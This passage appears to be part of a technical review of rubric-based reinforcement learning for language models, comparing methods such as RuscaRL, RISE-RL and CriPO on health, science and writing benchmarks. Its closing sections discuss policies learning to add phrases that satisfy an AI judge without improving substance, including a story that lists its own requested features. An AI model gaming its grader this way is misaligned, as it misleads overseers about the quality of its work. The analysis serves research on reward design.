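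But the proof assumes that the added criteria belong to the true reward, and a language model may write criteria that don't. When Ryu and colleagues tested the method, it raised recall to 38.7%, the highest of any reward they tried. However, the answers were still 8,736 characters long and met 36.9% of the absence criteria, slightly less than with the static sum. The new criteria may have given the policy more to include without making it better at leaving things out.

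Generated criteria can also contradict each other. Suppose a speaker in a video says "nice job", and the policy's answers disagree about whether this is praise or sarcasm. One criterion might reward answers that cite the speaker's smile as evidence of praise, while another rewards answers that cite the flat tone as evidence of sarcasm. If the two criteria have equal weights, an answer of each kind gets the same score, and the policy learns nothing from comparing them.

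In *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence*, Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2026) make the related argument that general criteria can leave several interpretations of a person's behaviour equally plausible. They therefore replace the rubric with tests for evidence that favours one answer over another. They compared this method with fixed rubrics and with RLER and RLAC, two methods that change the criteria during training. The tasks were recognising intentions (IntentQA), sentiment (MOSEI) and humour (UR-FUNNY), and following a user's preferences (PrefEval).

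| Reward | IntentQA | MOSEI | UR-FUNNY | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 55.25 | 64.86 | 63.11 | 44.72 |
| Fixed rubrics | 55.60 | 65.03 | 64.72 | 56.45 |
| RLER | 56.31 | 65.19 | 64.52 | 56.12 |
| RLAC | 56.75 | 67.15 | 61.96 | 55.27 |
| Evidence tests | 58.48 | 70.93 | 69.46 | 75.38 |

Both methods with changing criteria beat fixed rubrics on two tasks and did worse on the other two. On UR-FUNNY, RLAC scored below the untrained model. These scores, averaged over three runs, are totals, so they don't show whether contradictory criteria caused the losses.

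*RARE* also found that changing criteria can produce worse results than using a fixed rubric. Its adapted version of RLER keeps the original criteria and adds up to five on which the current scripts differ most. This version scored 70.37 on video scripts, compared with 71.98 for the fixed rubric and 75.80 for flaw-based replacements. RLER and the replacement method both chose criteria that separated the current scripts, so separating them is not enough to make a new criterion useful.

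## Experiments that help the policy meet criteria it keeps missing

The *RuACT* test showed that a small model can often meet a criterion when its prompt states it. Training could therefore give the policy hints from the rubric, so that it produces successes to learn from. But users don't supply a rubric, so the behaviour has to carry over to prompts without hints.

### Hints inside the response group

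RuscaRL (Zhou et al., 2025) adds rubric criteria to the prompts during training. The number of criteria varies within each response group and decreases as training continues. GRPO compares all the responses in a group, whether or not their prompts included criteria.

Comparing responses written with hints to those written without them can distort the training signal. Suppose four responses with hints each earn a reward of 0.75, and four without hints each earn 0.25. The hinted responses then each have an advantage of +1 and the unhinted ones −1, so the update discourages every response the policy wrote without hints.

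Hou and colleagues used RuscaRL as a baseline, and it improved scores much less than ordinary rubric training did. Averaged over eight benchmarks of writing, chat, health and science, Qwen3-14B scored 57.1 before training, 58.9 after RuscaRL and 67.2 after ordinary rubric training. Its creative-writing score fell from 64.9 to 42.8 under RuscaRL. In the two runs they plot, the reward dropped abruptly after about 100 steps, when most of the hints were gone, and only partly recovered. They suggest that the policy had learned to write well with hints but not without them, and that long lists of criteria may have distracted it from the user's request.

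However, RuscaRL beat ordinary GRPO in Xia and colleagues' tests, by 1.4 points for Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points for Qwen3-4B. Training settings may explain part of the disagreement with Hou and colleagues. Xia and colleagues also tried DAPO, a variant of GRPO that lets unlikely tokens gain probability faster, penalises overlong answers and drops the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without any hints, Qwen3-4B scored 66.8 on the medical test prompts with DAPO, compared with 57.8 with GRPO. Hou and colleagues used the same three settings in their ordinary rubric training, but their RuscaRL run kept the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Some of RuscaRL's deficit in their comparison may therefore come from that penalty and not from the removal of hints.

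### Learning from hinted responses separately

RISE-RL, the method that Hou and colleagues propose, keeps hinted responses out of the group that GRPO compares. Early in training, it adds the following steps to ordinary rubric training:

1. The policy writes eight responses to the original prompt, and the training judge grades them.
2. RISE-RL multiplies each criterion's weight by the number of responses that fail it, and selects the five criteria with the highest results.
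3. The policy writes eight more responses, this time with the selected criteria at the end of the prompt.
4. The judge grades these on the whole rubric, and RISE-RL keeps only those that score above the average of the unhinted responses.
5. A separate loss makes the kept responses more likely under the original prompt, without the hints.

In the fever example, three of the four responses lack the correct dose, which is worth 3 points, so this criterion has a priority of 9, compared with 4 for rest and 2 for fluids. A hinted response that gave only the correct dose would earn 3 points, below the average of 3.25, and RISE-RL would discard it. A response that gave the dose and mentioned fluids would earn 5, and the policy would learn from it.

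The separate loss gives a response more weight the further it beats the average. Within each response, it concentrates on tokens that the policy would be unlikely to write without the hints. The update for each token is 0.1/(p + 0.1) times as strong as in ordinary imitation, where p is the token's probability under the original prompt. A token with a probability of 1% gets 91% of the ordinary strength, and one with a probability of 90% gets 10%.

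Guidance ends when the reward gap between hinted and unhinted responses levels off, and ordinary training then continues. For Qwen3-14B, this happened around step 60 in health and step 80 in writing. Continuing guidance throughout the health run produced a HealthBench score of 56.0, lower than the 59.4 reached when guidance ended at step 60 and the 57.9 reached without guidance.

### Results on the difficult criteria

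Hou and colleagues graded RISE-RL on the same 16 health questions as the ordinary run, with Qwen3-4B as the policy. Neither policy saw hints during this test.

| Criteria | Training | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 391 | Ordinary | 38.8% | 43.9% | 46.8% |
| All 391 | RISE-RL | 37.8% | 44.1% | 53.9% |
| 230 initially difficult | Ordinary | 16.1% | 21.1% | 25.9% |
| 230 initially difficult | RISE-RL | 15.7% | 22.0% | 33.1% |
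| 100 initially well satisfied | Ordinary | 78.1% | 81.1% | 82.5% |
| 100 initially well satisfied | RISE-RL | 76.5% | 78.1% | 86.2% |

By step 300, RISE-RL scored 7.2 points higher than ordinary training on the difficult criteria and 3.6 points higher on the well-satisfied ones. These gains were 10% and 21%, respectively, of the improvement still possible after ordinary training. RISE-RL therefore improved performance across the rubric, but the policy still failed two thirds of the difficult criteria.

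The timing is surprising because a lead should have appeared by step 100 if the hints directly taught the difficult criteria, and none did. Guidance may have made some very rare behaviours slightly less rare, which GRPO then needed many steps to build on. The simple model of independent criteria predicts this sort of slow start. Chance differences between the two training runs could also explain the timing, since Hou and colleagues report no repeated runs.

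The sample is also small. RISE-RL did better on the difficult criteria for 13 of the 16 questions. If the two policies were equally good, RISE-RL would do better on at least 13 about 1% of the time. On the complete HealthBench test, however, the 4B policies scored 52.3 with RISE-RL and 52.0 with ordinary training. HealthBench weights its criteria and the checkpoints may differ, but a real seven-point lead should have produced a larger difference. The 16 questions therefore probably overstate the benefit for this model.

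Across the eight benchmarks, RISE-RL improved on ordinary training by an average of 3.3 points for Qwen3-14B, compared with 1.3 points for the 4B model. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the improvement. On two writing benchmarks, the 4B model averaged 59.4 with RISE-RL, while ordinary training reached 58.2 in about the same time and 57.2 when it ran longer.

The choice of hints matters, though perhaps less than the design of RISE-RL implies. On ResearchQA, the 4B model scored 74.5 with ordinary training, 76.1 with five randomly chosen criteria as hints and 77.1 with the criteria that RISE-RL selects, so random hints gave more than half the gain. On GPQA-Diamond, however, random hints scored 42.9, below the 47.7 from ordinary training, while RISE-RL scored 49.1.

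### Correcting individual tokens

CriPO, a method by Xia and colleagues, gives a copy of the policy extra information and uses the copy's predictions to correct the policy. It doesn't train on hinted responses.

For never-met criteria, CriPO takes the best response in the group and prompts the copy to revise it to meet up to three of them. CriPO then goes through the original response token by token and compares the copy's next-token probabilities with the policy's, without having the copy write out the revision. In an answer about anaemia, the copy might assign a high probability to an explanation about plasma at a point where the policy would move on to treatment. An added loss shifts the policy's probabilities towards the copy's. This loss uses only the tokens where the probabilities differ most, about a third of the tokens in the first training batch.

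For suppressed criteria, CriPO uses responses with negative advantages. It prompts the copy to remove whatever meets the criterion, then marks up to ten tokens to which the copy now assigns a low probability. If an above-average response in the group also meets the criterion, CriPO cancels the penalty on the marked tokens. Otherwise, it gives them an advantage of +0.1. In the fever example, the aim would be to give the tokens that state the dose in response C an advantage of +0.1 and keep the penalty on the rest.

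Xia and colleagues compared CriPO with RuscaRL and with HeRL, a 2026 method in which the policy revises failed responses using the criteria they missed. The scores below are averages over five medical and science benchmarks. Training did not use GPT-4o-mini for rewards.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B, GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-1.7B, training judge | Qwen3-4B, GPT-4o-mini | Qwen3-4B, training judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
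| None | 57.4 | 41.1 | 64.2 | 53.4 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 61.2 | 45.3 | 69.1 | 60.0 |
| RuscaRL | 62.6 | 46.8 | 71.2 | 62.5 |
| HeRL | 63.0 | 47.0 | 70.7 | 60.8 |
| CriPO | 64.1 | 48.3 | 72.4 | 63.6 |

CriPO had the highest average under both judges. In both medicine and science, it also beat GRPO in all three repeated runs of the 4B model, so its lead is unlikely to be due to chance.

Xia and colleagues first reported that CriPO matched GRPO's best score in about half as many steps. The revised version of their paper supports this with runs twice as long. For both model sizes in both domains, CriPO reached GRPO's best score within 150 to 200 steps of a 400-step run, and a full run took only about 7% longer than with GRPO. These scores came from the training judge, so the reduction in steps may be smaller under a stricter judge.

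### How much each repair contributes

The revised paper adds the two repairs one at a time and grades the results with the training judge. Teaching the never-met criteria raised the average score from 45.3 to 47.7 for the 1.7B model and from 60.0 to 62.1 for the 4B model. Correcting the penalties on suppressed criteria then raised the scores to 48.3 and 63.6. Most of the gain came from teaching, but the revised paper doesn't test the penalty correction alone. In the first version, which did, penalty correction alone scored higher than teaching alone on the 4B model (68.9 against 66.4), so it is still unclear which repair matters more.

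It is also uncertain whether the penalty correction works by protecting the right content. Formatting or punctuation made up 44% of the tokens it marked, and only 22% carried medical knowledge or other substantive meaning. Xia and colleagues tested whether the choice of tokens mattered by correcting the same number of random tokens instead.

| Qwen3-4B, medical training | Medical test prompts | HealthBench |
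|---|---|---|
| Teaching only | 61.4 | 64.2 |
| Teaching and random penalty correction | 61.6 | 65.1 |
| Teaching and selected penalty correction | 63.1 | 65.6 |

Selecting the tokens made a clear difference on the medical test prompts. On HealthBench, random tokens produced most of the improvement, although differences this small may be noise.

Xia and colleagues classified 708 suppressed criteria and found that 178 called for conciseness and 116 called for avoiding something, together 42% of the total. They acknowledge that when an answer meets a criterion by leaving something out, it may contain no token that represents the omission, so CriPO has nothing obvious to protect. Adding the penalty correction also increased the average response from about 830 tokens to 1,290, so it may work against some of the conciseness criteria it is supposed to help.

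### What the gains say about the cause

RISE-RL improved performance on difficult criteria while still combining scores with a weighted sum. CriPO's teaching step also raised scores under the same formula. Unless these gains come entirely from judge error or chance, the formula can't be the only reason the policy keeps missing criteria.

Xia and colleagues also tested the copy by having it write revised answers. On the medical test prompts, groups of responses from the untrained 4B model had an average of 3.20 criteria each that no response met. The best of four revised answers met an average of 1.98 of them. According to the judge, then, the model could meet most of these criteria when asked, even though none of its ordinary responses had.

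This still doesn't show how much of the gain comes from never-met criteria, because RISE-RL also gives hints about criteria that some responses already meet. If a hinted response includes a suppressed behaviour and also meets the rubric's other criteria, learning from it can solve the suppression problem too. CriPO's teaching step is a cleaner test because it targets only never-met criteria, but its measured effect on them was small. On medical prompts, it reduced their average number from 3.01 with ordinary GRPO to 2.85.

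More varied responses could explain some of the improvement. In the health run with Qwen3-14B, guidance raised the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its word choices are, from 0.5 to 2.5. CriPO's teaching step also slowed the usual fall in entropy. When responses vary more, GRPO has more differences to learn from on all kinds of criteria. This would be consistent with RISE-RL's gains on criteria that were already well satisfied.

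DAPO's results somewhat support this explanation. DAPO scored higher than CriPO on all three medical benchmarks without ever showing the policy a criterion. But DAPO changes several settings at once, so variety may not be the reason. Adding CriPO to DAPO raised the score on the medical test prompts by another 1.6 points, to 68.4, and RISE-RL also improved results when similar settings were already in use. Information about specific criteria therefore seems to help, but the policy may also miss many criteria because ordinary GRPO settings restrict what it tries.

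### Whether the policy meets the criteria in substance

A hint can teach the policy to add words that satisfy the judge without making the answer much better. In the example of the pregnant woman driving to Lake Tahoe, all eight RISE-RL responses at step 300 gave both the disclaimer and the advice to see an obstetric provider, compared with three from ordinary training. The best response from ordinary training already told the woman to ask her obstetrician before deciding, and lacked only the statement that the answer doesn't replace personal medical advice. The best RISE-RL response included that statement in its first sentence.

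But the RISE-RL response also had better content. It said that being far from her usual hospital was a greater concern than the altitude, and that a short trip might be reasonable if the pregnancy had been uncomplicated. The grading was lenient towards the ordinary response, which received credit for practical preparation although it mentioned only locating a hospital and having a plan. That criterion lists checking the route, traffic and weather, and carrying documents and hospital items.

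A more serious problem appears in a creative-writing example, where the prompt asked for a scene from a gladiator's day without combat. The RISE-RL story included a fight and ended by listing its own sensory details, emotions and political themes, all of which the prompt had requested. The story from ordinary training also had a fight, but its closing note was shorter. Hou and colleagues acknowledge the faults in the RISE-RL story, but list a score of 14.1 for RISE-RL and 12.0 for ordinary training. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the writing and gave no reward during training, so using a separate judge doesn't guarantee that such faults lower the score.

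Scoring with GPT-4o-mini is also a limited check on CriPO, because *MetaRubric* found that this judge often credits responses for content they don't contain. Even so, CriPO's lead over GRPO on the medical test prompts fell from 5.3 points under the training judge to 3.5 under GPT-4o-mini. Xia and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5.6-luna, to count never-met and suppressed criteria in a small sample, but not to compare the trained policies.

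Some evidence points to substantive improvement. In one example, a premature baby has bloody stools and a swollen abdomen. The GRPO policy recognised a possible serious bowel disease but chose endoscopy as the first test, while the CriPO policy correctly chose abdominal X-rays and explained why. RISE-RL has broader evidence from tests with known answers. Its 14B model answered 81.6% of MedQA questions correctly, compared with 78.2% after ordinary training. The 4B model improved by only one point, from 68.4% with ordinary training to 69.4%.

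These tests don't show whether the policy met the specific criteria in its hints. Hou and colleagues don't name the judge for their comparison on the 16 health questions, and neither they nor Xia and colleagues regraded the targeted criteria with a reference panel. Neither paper compares medical answers without a rubric, though doing so reversed the result for the policy that Mahmoud and colleagues audited.
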